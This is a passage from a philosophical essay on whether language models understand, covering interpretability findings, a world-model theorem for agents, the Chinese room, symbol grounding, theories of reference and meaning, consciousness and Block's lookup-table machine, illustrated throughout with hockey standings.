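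Conceptual understanding requires features. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that corresponds to one thing or property. A network with a feature for the Boston Bruins would activate it for the team's name, for "Boston's NHL team" and, if it can process images, for a picture of the sweater. The feature should respond more strongly to the Bruins than to other teams, or it might only be a feature for hockey. The network must also use the feature. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded in this way to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model said it was the bridge.

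Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features. Some of these connections represent fixed facts. If the weights connect the Bruins feature to a feature for Boston, activating the first helps activate the second, and the network can report where the team plays. Other facts change as the network reads. To follow a written play-by-play, it would have to update its activations whenever a team scored or a player left the penalty box. Beckmann and Queloz's main evidence that networks can do this comes from the Othello experiments.

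Principled understanding requires a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out a general procedure. A network might store thousands of facts like "a 65-12-5 hockey record is worth 135 points", but it would have the principle only if it had a circuit that computed twice the wins plus the overtime losses for any record. Many language models have a circuit that completes repeated names. If "Connor McDavid" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit helps to predict "McDavid" after the next "Connor". It works for any name, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts. They do count a small network that first memorised sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and later developed a general method for them.

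A network with such a circuit may still be unable to work out a new rule. For example, it might have the NHL's points rule in its weights but fail to infer another league's rule from a few results in its prompt. Beckmann and Queloz treat having a rule and inferring a new one as separate abilities, and argue that the first can count as understanding even without the second.

Beckmann and Queloz also find that networks rarely rely on a single mechanism. A language model's general circuits, memorised passages and crude shortcuts all operate at once, and the output combines their effects. In one study they cite, researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly processed an argument's logical form, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples and "vegetations" than an equally valid one about fruit. Mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the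 content had outweighed the logical circuit. In another study, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and to answer questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even wide success on tests can't show which mechanisms produced it.

### What a capable agent has to contain

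*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that agents, which choose actions to reach goals, need a world model to succeed. The paper defines a world model as estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. It shows that anyone who can observe a sufficiently capable agent's choices can recover such estimates from them.

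The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two possible actions and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Its goals can be sequences of steps or choices between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

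Suppose a simulated skater scores on a fraction p of shots from a certain spot, and we want to find out p. We set a goal that the skater can meet in either of two ways:

- tap the stick on the left, then take 100 shots and score at most k times
- tap the stick on the right, then take 100 shots and score more than k times.

The skater has to choose before taking a shot. If p is 0.12, a good skater taps right when k is 5 and left when k is 20. A perfect one switches from right to left at exactly k = 12, and 12 divided by 100 is p. We learn this from the taps alone, without seeing a single shot. The same method, applied to every state and action, recovers the whole model. For an imperfect agent, the error in each estimate is at most

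√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The skater's goal has 201 steps, one for the tap and two for each of the 100 shots (getting into position and the result). If δ is 0.1, the estimate of p is within 3.4 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 shots, it would be within 0.34 percentage points. An agent that can reach longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

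Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

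The theorem doesn't establish Hinton and Sutskever's view that text prediction requires a model, because predicting the next word isn't the same as pursuing a goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Even when such an agent acts perfectly, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices. The theorem applies more directly to language models that carry out long tasks, although it assumes a finite, unchanging environment, and the real world is neither.

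The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. It applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design, which would include a giant table listing the right action for every goal and situation. Someone who thinks understanding depends on internal structure could accept the theorem and still deny that the table understands anything.

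### Several models for the same predictions

The most direct objection is that different models can make the same predictions. The full-season formula and the points rule give the same answer for every 82-game record and take the same number of bits. A code that used fewer bits for smaller numbers would make the points rule slightly shorter, because it contains no number as large as 82. But that difference would come only from how we chose to write numbers down.

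A defender can answer that real text is more varied than a list of final standings. Newspapers print standings from October to April, and sports sites explain how points work. If we add 100 records from partway through the season, the points rule still takes 232 bits, but the full-season formula needs about 800 more bits to correct its mistakes. A network trained on such varied text is much less likely to learn the wrong formula than one trained on final totals alone.

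More data can't help a system learn what causes what if the data doesn't vary in the relevant way, and Richens and colleagues give a reason to expect this even in very capable agents. Suppose a simulated rink has two properties that change together: whether the home team is pressing and whether the crowd is loud. An agent could plan perfectly in that rink without knowing which causes the other, because almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with either causal direction. The direction would matter if the team moved to an empty arena. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, but an agent can achieve a great many goals in a single environment without one.

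Two structures can give the same answer in every possible case. The points rule and the full-season formula would do so if the formula used the number of games actually played instead of 82. Nobody could then tell which of the two a network used by asking it about real or imaginary records. On an ability-based account, the network would understand the points system equally well with either. Someone who cares about structure would have to look inside the network to find out which one it had.

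Even given this objection, good predictions over varied data make it likely that a network has some compact model of what varies in the data, but they don't guarantee that the model contains the right causes. Kepler's laws, for example, described the planets' orbits without the force that Newton later used to explain them.

### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* that a network with the right world model would still fall short of human understanding. They use "world model" to mean a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim that understanding doesn't consist in having such a model, but not that AI systems can't understand. They give three cases from philosophy.

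The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first. Chains of falling dominoes then test possible divisors. One stretch of dominoes falls if the machine finds a divisor, and another falls if it finds none. With a model that tracked every domino, we could explain why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls by pointing out that its neighbours never fell, and we could explain the neighbours in the same way. The illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino.

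Gupta and Pruthi's second case comes from mathematics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof also want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can verify the proof but struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi hold that a model of a proof's logical states could confirm each step but couldn't identify the crucial one, explain why someone would think of it, or describe the overall strategy.

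The third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Karl Popper argued that someone can picture all this and still not understand the theory if they don't know what problem it was meant to solve. Bohr proposed the restriction on orbits because heated elements give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, which earlier physics could not explain.

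Defenders could reply that a world model may include abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this. They argue that if anything can count as a state, any failure of understanding can be repaired by adding another one, and the idea of a world model no longer explains anything.

That is a good answer to someone who adds states only to save the theory, but it is less effective against someone who finds them in a network. Researchers could train a network to predict which dominoes fall and look for activations that distinguish prime inputs from others. If changing those activations changed the predictions for both the prime stretch and the divisor stretch, primality would be a state that the network used, whatever the theorists had assumed. The compression argument gives a reason to expect this. "The prime stretch falls when the input is prime" replaces many separate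 facts about dominoes, so the concept would help a network predict them with limited resources.

The other two cases are harder to answer this way. For proofs, a defender can point out that mathematicians also write about strategy and motivation, and that predicting their explanations would require more than checking steps. But this extends the model from the proof to how mathematicians think about it, which partly concedes the point. For Bohr's atom, the answer depends on what the network is supposed to understand. A model of electrons supplies knowledge of how an atom behaves but not of why Bohr proposed a theory about it, much as a person can know that an overtime loss earns a point without knowing why the league made that rule.

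Gupta and Pruthi's cases therefore count against concluding that a network understands as people do just because it tracks the board. They don't count against the more modest claim that tracking the board is part of understanding the game. Beckmann and Queloz, who add principles to concepts and states, already accept that understanding involves more than tracking.

### What should be inside

If Hinton and Sutskever are right, a network that predicts hockey reports well should keep track of the score and use it. Changing the score represented in its activations should change everything it writes that depends on the score. The sceptical position predicts the opposite. The same features should be active whether the input is a newspaper report of the game, a list of its events or a commentary in French. Networks that predict new reports more accurately should also have more accurate models of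 the games.

These models should represent some parts of a subject better than others. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a network learns a distinction only if doing so improves its predictions. Almost every match report depends on the score, so tracking the score helps a network predict the text. The temperature of the ice rarely affects what a reporter writes, so a network might not represent it at all, although players notice it immediately.

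The position also does not imply that the models will be tidy. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people reduce what they understand to a few principles partly because they have to teach it and prove to others that they understand it. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so its model may be accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow. The position is therefore compatible with finding many heuristics alongside a working record of the score. It would be much less plausible if researchers could read the score from the best predictors' activations but found that changing it there made no difference to what those networks wrote about the game.

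## The case that understanding needs contact with the world or conscious experience

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that a language model understands hockey even if editing its internal representation of the score changed everything it wrote about the game. They think no internal structure or level of performance is enough by itself. Some think the model also needs the right connection to real games, players and pucks, and others think it needs conscious experience. These requirements are separate, because a robot might play hockey without conscious experience, and a mind cut off from the world since birth might still have it.

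### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as what a customer did in a restaurant. Schank held that the programs understood the stories. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a lot of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one set of characters with another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that look like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

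For a language model, the rule book would consist of parameters and instructions to multiply and add. A model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions to process each word or part of a word. At one step a second, Searle would spend more than 600 years on this and know no more Chinese at the end. The argument therefore applies to neural networks as directly as it did to Schank's programs.

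The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the more general argument that Searle published in 1984. It has three premises:

- Programs are purely formal. They respond to the shapes of symbols and not to what the symbols mean.
- Human minds have contents, so that a thought can be about a hamburger or a hockey game.
- Rules for handling shapes (syntax) neither amount to meaning (semantics) nor are enough to produce it.

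If all three are true, no program is enough by itself to produce a mind. Searle offers the room as support for the third.

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system may. That system includes the man, the rules, the stored characters and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything else in the system and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

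Several philosophers think this answer fails. If someone asked Searle in Chinese which hockey team he supported, the program might name a different team from his. David Cole uses such cases to argue that any understanding the program created would belong to a distinct mind, with its own beliefs and memories. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then be no evidence about that mind. This blocks the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", but it gives no reason to think that anything does.

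In the robot reply, the program has a body with cameras, wheels and arms, so it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle responded by adding a ticker tape to the room. It prints digits from a video camera, and the man follows the rules for using them without knowing where they come from. He has more symbols to match but still doesn't know what any of them mean. Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't show that every link between a camera and a symbol would fail, because a man reading a tape may be the wrong kind of link, though nobody had worked out what the right kind was.

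Other critics distrust the intuition behind the Chinese room. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker explains that the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light, and thinks the room slows computation down in the same way. If each word took 600 years, the exchange would be hard to recognise as a conversation. David Chalmers attacks the form of the argument with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. A running program is a physical process, as baking is, and the dispute is about what such a process can produce.

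These objections leave Searle's conclusion unproved, but they don't explain how a network's symbols could come to mean anything. Even people who reject his Chinese room argument face that problem.

### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the symbol grounding problem its name in 1990. Someone who knows no language at all might try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters, and eventually back to ones they had already looked up. The dictionary wouldn't supply grounding, which is the connection between a symbol, or an internal state, and the thing in the world it is about.

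*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad's question was narrower than Searle's. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something without a person to interpret them, whether or not the system understood anything. His proposed solution was to connect symbols to internal records of how things look and of what distinguishes one category from another, which he expected neural networks to be good at learning. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text works with lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, so it seems to be as stuck as the person with the dictionary.

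Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this case against language models in 2020. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, meaning which tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. The octopus has learned the form of the messages, but it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut.

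Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed if a castaway asked it how to build a coconut catapult. It would have no appropriate answer because it had never come across the objects involved. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose instead that the castaways might never notice the octopus. The original argument predicted a failure that anyone could look for, but the new version holds that the octopus's messages lack meaning of their own however good they are. No successful answer could refute that, so a reply has to come from a theory of what gives words their meaning.

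### Borrowing reference from other people

Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student called Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Luke refers to Peano because he got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain this, because that sentence is all he has ever read about Peano, and its description fits Gödel.

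This is an externalist theory of reference, of the kind Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and calls it a beech. The statement is false, because "beech" still means whatever tree the experts use it for, even when this speaker says it.

If the theory is right, a model's isolation matters less than it seemed to. The histories of the words in its training text can connect them to things even if the model has no access to those things. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to write about Peano and to ask to be let out. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's words refer, though he is an imperfect comparison because he has a human brain and badly wants to get out. Mandelkern and Linzen argue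 that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, not on whether it has ever seen what it writes about. They don't claim to have proved that its words do refer.

The main difficulty concerns intentions. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), quote Kripke's condition that anyone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears about the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and names a dog "Gretzky" has started a new chain. It's unclear whether a language model can intend to continue an existing one. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention of the kind we attribute to small children would be enough, but they leave open whether models have even that.

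Others try to explain reference without the intention. Millière and Buckner describe Koch's proposal that a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use, which keeps new uses consistent with old ones. Pepp drops the requirement and uses involuntary reference and children's speech to argue that mechanical repetition can pass a name on.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine bibliotechnism, their name for the view that a model's text gets its meaning from text people wrote, much as a library's contents do. They find that this view has trouble explaining how models can introduce new names, such as names for parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. If a model designed a new power-play formation and called it the Lantern, no earlier speaker could have given that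 name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have the necessary intention, provided that attributing beliefs and intentions to it is the most workable way to explain what it does. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind.

Externalism gives a good answer to the claim that a text-only model's words can't be about anything. But reference requires so little that it is weak evidence of understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even n-gram models, the old autocomplete programs, produce meaningful text. A model could refer to the real Gordie Howe and still get every fact about his career wrong.

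### A concept's place among other concepts

Another reply is that meaning doesn't have to come from reference. We know what "perpetual motion machine" means although there has never been one. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning arises from a concept's relations to other concepts, and that language models probably capture important parts of meaning. Text is full of evidence about these relations because people use them whenever they write. The hockey term "power play" fits this theory well. A photograph of five skaters facing four doesn't explain what a power play is, because much of the term's meaning lies in its connections to penalties, numbers of skaters and time on the clock.

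Relations alone, however, can fit more than one world. If "left" named the side of a hockey rink we call right, and "right" named the other, every sentence in the rule book would still be true. A network could therefore have all the relations between left wing, right wing and the rest correct without those relations determining which side is which. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, so something outside the network has to pick out the one that fits our world.

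Millière and Buckner list further problems. If a concept's meaning depends on the whole web, changing one part could change every meaning in it. Statistical associations between words may not amount to the inferences the theory requires. Ned Block's original version of the theory also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense.

A defender could combine the two theories. The relations would supply most of what the model knows about a left wing, and the history of the word would fix which side "left" refers to. That seems reasonable to me, but the defender would have to give up the claim that roles are enough by themselves.

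### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can connect a network's internal states to the world in a way that doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. They start from theories of how brain states come to be about things. These theories require that a state carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and that the system use that information. These two conditions don't explain how a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a brain state that flies cause and bees sometimes cause too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees and can never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore also require that the state have a function, acquired through evolution or learning. If the state's function is to detect flies, its response to a bee is a mistake.

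A text-only model gets information about hockey indirectly, from people who watched the games. It is harder to show that the model has a function that concerns the world, because predicting the next word is a task within language. If a game report names the wrong winner, a model that predicts the wrong name has done that task correctly. But developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and truthfulness is often one of the criteria. An answer that gives the 2022-23 Bruins 135 points should get a better rating than one that gives them 140, because the team actually earned 135. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false one counts as a misrepresentation. More tentatively, they extend the argument to models that learn a task from examples in a prompt, and to models trained on the moves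 of a game, where the rules set a standard of success.

Raters reward what they believe, so training can't distinguish a state that tracks the facts from one that tracks what raters take to be the facts. The frog example has the same problem, with flies and bees in place of true and convincing answers. Automatic checks avoid this problem in some cases. A computer can check a points total against the official standings, but it can't as easily check advice about defending a two-on-one.

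*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different complaint, that Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the question of whether models understand language. They acknowledge this. Brain cells that respond to edges represent edges without understanding them, and they think the same may be true of a network's internal states. Even if their argument succeeds, it establishes only one condition that understanding may need.

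### Pictures, video and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to question whether training on images or controlling a robot would settle the matter. Millions of people wear a brain implant that records everything they see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the words "slap shot" with the wind-up, the crack of the stick and the movements of the arms. It would still have only recordings, just as a language model has only text. The recordings contain far more information about the world, and contain it more directly, but they differ from text only in degree.

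They also argue that the case for some networks trained on pictures is weaker than the case for text-only models. CLIP was trained to match photographs with their captions, which in their view gave it no function of representing the world correctly. SayCan connected a language model to a robot that could fetch an apple, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. They more readily accept an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room. It moved around the room, learned that a strange object was called a "dax", and was then rewarded for picking up the right object when told to.

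The verdict on CLIP seems too strict. Captions mostly describe their photographs, so matching them well depends on what the photographs show. People supply this link to the world, as they do when they rate a chatbot's answers. The point about SayCan is more convincing: a body doesn't change what a network has learned if nothing the body does affects its training.

A text-only network might lack less about hockey than one would expect. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few colour names with the numbers that computers use to display those colours. It then gave good numbers for other colour names. Other researchers found that simple linear formulas could translate between the internal states of text-only models and those of models trained only on images. Text seems to largely capture the relations between things,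 and a few examples may be enough to connect those relations to something outside text. For instance, one labelled photograph of a rink would establish which side is left.

Other gaps would be harder to fill. Match reports rarely mention the temperature of the ice or how far a defender's hips turn before an attacker cuts inside. The model also couldn't skate, or call offside from a video if it can't take in video. It might still call offside correctly from a list of the players' and puck's positions, so failing with video would show that it lacks a sense, not necessarily that it doesn't understand the rule.

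### What experience might add

Harnad later argued that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. Searle also came to describe the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness, though the original didn't directly support that. Terry Horgan defends the connection with consciousness, arguing that a thought can be about something in its own right only if the thinker has conscious experiences that are themselves about things.

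The case for requiring experience is most persuasive when the subject is a feeling, such as what it is like to lose in overtime. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even though she knows the definition. Experience may also matter for less emotional subjects. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still learn something from seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Some philosophers think this kind of grasp needs conscious imagination.

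There are several arguments against the claim that understanding requires conscious experience. People often feel that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling is a poor guide. We say that toddlers and dogs understand some words without first finding out what they experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. If understanding English requires experience, zombies don't understand it, but no test could tell them from people who do, and evolution couldn't have favoured one over the other.

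Chen and colleagues suggest a middle position, in which experiencing love may be the only way to build a good internal model of it, but the understanding consists in the model and not in the experience. It is then a factual question whether a network could build a good model of a feeling without having it, for example by reading thousands of players' accounts of losing in overtime. Someone who thinks experience is part of understanding would answer that such a network had learned only what players say about the feeling.

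On either view, a network could understand the standings, in the sense of having the right internal model or abilities, without being conscious. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of these researchers think consciousness depends on the workings of living bodies. Others think the models lack particular features that future AI systems could have, such as feedback loops or a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system. In one survey, however, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own statements are no help because they conflict. When asked in 2024, it replied that it understood English words, and minutes later that it lacked genuine comprehension.

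The weaker kind of understanding wouldn't settle whether a network has moral status either, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake. On one common view, moral status depends on whether a being can suffer or feel pleasure. A newborn's pain matters even though the newborn understands nothing about hockey, and a network might explain the points system perfectly without feeling anything. On another view, moral status depends on having desires, but a network could work out who won a game without caring about the result. Evidence of feelings or desires would have to come from something other than a test of hockey knowledge.

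### What looking inside a network could settle

Pavlick argued in 2023 that grounding is ultimately an empirical question, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). On this view, researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. This approach works for only some of the disputes above.

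It works best for conceptual roles. Piantadosi and Hill say that we can determine a model's meanings only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. If a model's state for "power play" had no systematic connection to its state for "penalty", their theory would treat that as evidence that the model lacked the concept of a power play, however well it wrote.

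Researchers can partly test the theory about functions in the same way. Probes and interventions can show whether a state carries information about the score and whether the network uses it. They can't show what the state is for, as Millière and Buckner stress, because that depends on a theory of function and on what training rewarded. Researchers could at least compare a model before and after training on human ratings to see which states the training strengthened.

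What a network's words refer to depends mostly on facts outside the network. If a second league used the NHL's points system, one couldn't tell from a network's parameters alone which of the two leagues it had been trained on. Interpretability could still bear on the argument over intentions, if an intention is an internal state that guides how a model uses a name.

Searle accepted that we would credit a perfectly humanlike robot with understanding, but only until we learned that a computer inside it was manipulating symbols. Finding an internal model of a hockey game inside a network would not affect his argument, nor would any other finding there, because the model would be more symbols.

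Researchers need a theory of consciousness to test a network for experience. If consciousness requires a global workspace, for example, they can look for one. Without a theory, they can't train a probe for experience as they would for the score, because they would first need some activations they knew to be conscious and others they knew were not.

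## The case that understanding is an ability that comes in degrees

On the fourth position, to understand something is to be able to do certain things. A network can do more or fewer of them, so understanding comes in degrees. People rarely need a theory of consciousness or reference to test for these abilities. To find out whether a job candidate understands hockey, a head coach might ask how to attack an aggressive penalty kill, then change the situation and ask again. The fourth position holds that this is the right kind of test for a network too.

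### What someone who understands hockey can do

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is, for the most part, its use in a language. Chen and colleagues explain that some philosophers have extended this to understanding. On this view, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whether or not they have a particular representation in their head. Wittgenstein also saw that a run of correct answers proves little. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines a pupil who has learned to count in twos and makes no mistakes up to 1,000, but then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The full-season formula goes wrong in much the same way when it is applied outside the 82-game season.

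In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle separates knowing how from knowing that. He argues that people exercise intelligence directly in what they do, not just in theorising beforehand. A defender who handles two attackers well knows how to do it, even if he can't explain it. But Ryle doesn't think reliable performance is enough, since a good clock keeps time and a trained seal does its tricks, yet we call neither intelligent. An intelligent performer also notices mistakes, corrects them and learns from other people's.

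Philosophers of science put more weight on reasoning about changed circumstances. According to James Woodward, grasping how something works means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose one team finishes 40-30-12, for 92 points, and another finishes 44-36-2, for 90. If overtime losses earned nothing, the first team would have 80 points and the second 88, so the second would rank higher. Henk de Regt emphasises recognising such consequences without exact calculation, such as seeing that the change would hurt teams that often lose in overtime. For Alison Hills, understanding includes being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words and apply it to a similar case.

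For hockey, these abilities would include:

- calling five skaters against four a power play, but not four against four after each team has taken a penalty
- working out the standings under a points rule that no league uses
- advising a defender who faces two attackers, and changing the advice if the one with the puck is a poor shooter
- explaining why a short-handed team shoots the puck down the ice, and why its opponents usually don't
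- predicting when a losing team will pull its goalie.

A system that only reads and writes could have all of these. It couldn't skate, but neither can some retired coaches.

*Explicating objectual understanding* proposes that people understand a subject through a theory they are committed to. How well they understand it depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how well justified their commitment is. We say outright that someone "understands" a subject only when their understanding is above some threshold. That threshold is presumably lower for a fan explaining a game to a friend than for an assistant coach.

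### Understanding as the best prediction

Daniel Dennett observed that we often predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals and assuming that it will act sensibly on them. He called this the intentional stance. A chess player can predict that a program will capture an undefended queen without reading its code. Someone who assumes that a language model understands the points rule can predict its answer for a 46-22-8 team in a few seconds. Calculating the same answer from the model's parameters would take billions of steps.

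Dennett argued that the patterns behind such predictions can be real, in reply to the objection that this view makes understanding a convenient fiction. As Freeborn states the idea, a pattern in some data is real if it has a description that is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. This is close to the compression argument, but it applies to what a system does, regardless of what the system contains.

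Under the stance, a system can succeed without counting as understanding. If we assume that the full-season formula's network understands the points rule, we predict 13 points for a 6-3-1 team, but the network outputs 85. We could still say it understands the rule if we also attribute to it the false belief that the 72 unplayed games were overtime losses. This interpretation correctly predicts 85 and all the network's other answers. Dennett accepted that two such interpretations can work equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

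### A machine with every conversation in a table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine, known as Blockhead, that would have all the conversational abilities listed above without understanding anything. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could discuss power plays and work out the standings of imaginary leagues.

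Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He rules out only certain ways of producing it, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. One of his examples of a method he rules out is a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. For Block, the machine's basic fault is that its processing is too simple, not that it copies. It would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy.

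The most common reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself estimated that it would need 10^1,500 conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considered a judge who types up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words. There are about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn, and the observable universe has a volume of only about 10^185 of the smallest units that physicists use. McDermott puts the whole table at about 10^17,500 entries for 50 exchanges. (Multiplying out the figure for one turn gives more than 10^18,000, which hardly helps.)

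Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a good answer to a definition, but it has much less force against someone who treats conversation as evidence of understanding. A language model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters contains 160 billion bits. That is too few to store a separate reply to each of 10^367 opening remarks, so the model must produce its replies in some more compact way.

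A program with a smaller lookup table might still be unimpressive. Block suggests a hybrid of a few small tables and a bag of tricks, like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to words such as "father". McDermott doubts that tricks could shrink the table enough without becoming serious AI. Suppose a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. The table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program that saves the name needs only one branch, but it then has a simple memory, which the table was supposed to do without.

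According to another reply, a real ability has to extend to cases that nobody listed, and the one-hour machine can't respond once the hour is over. Block points out that people also stop eventually, and that programmers could prepare a longer table for a longer test. He concedes that people, unlike the machine, could probably go on indefinitely if we ignored boredom, limited memory and death. But to say what we are ignoring, we have to describe people's internal mechanisms, which strict behaviourism doesn't allow.

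Dennett accepted part of this concession. He told Block that he would count sensible conversation as intelligence only if the system avoided an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replied that this makes internal processing part of the definition, as he had been arguing. Block seems to be right. Understanding can still be defined as an ability, provided that the system doesn't get it by listing the cases.

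Two critics dispute even this. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. McDermott questions whether it is unintelligent at all. Scientists with a working computer model of a human mind could convert it into a table automatically, without anyone imagining a conversation. Anyone who thought the original had mental states should then say the same of the table. The hockey example suggests otherwise. If we used the points rule to fill in all 3,486 totals and then deleted the rule, the table would give the same answers for full seasons but none for a team that had played ten games.

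### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn's account combines an ability with a condition on what produces it. A system S understands a property p of a target T to the extent that:

- S contains a part, M, that serves as an adequate model of some aspect of T
- M tracks p without memorising it
- stable links, called bridge principles, connect the parts of M to the parts of T
- S can use M to work out p, at least approximately.

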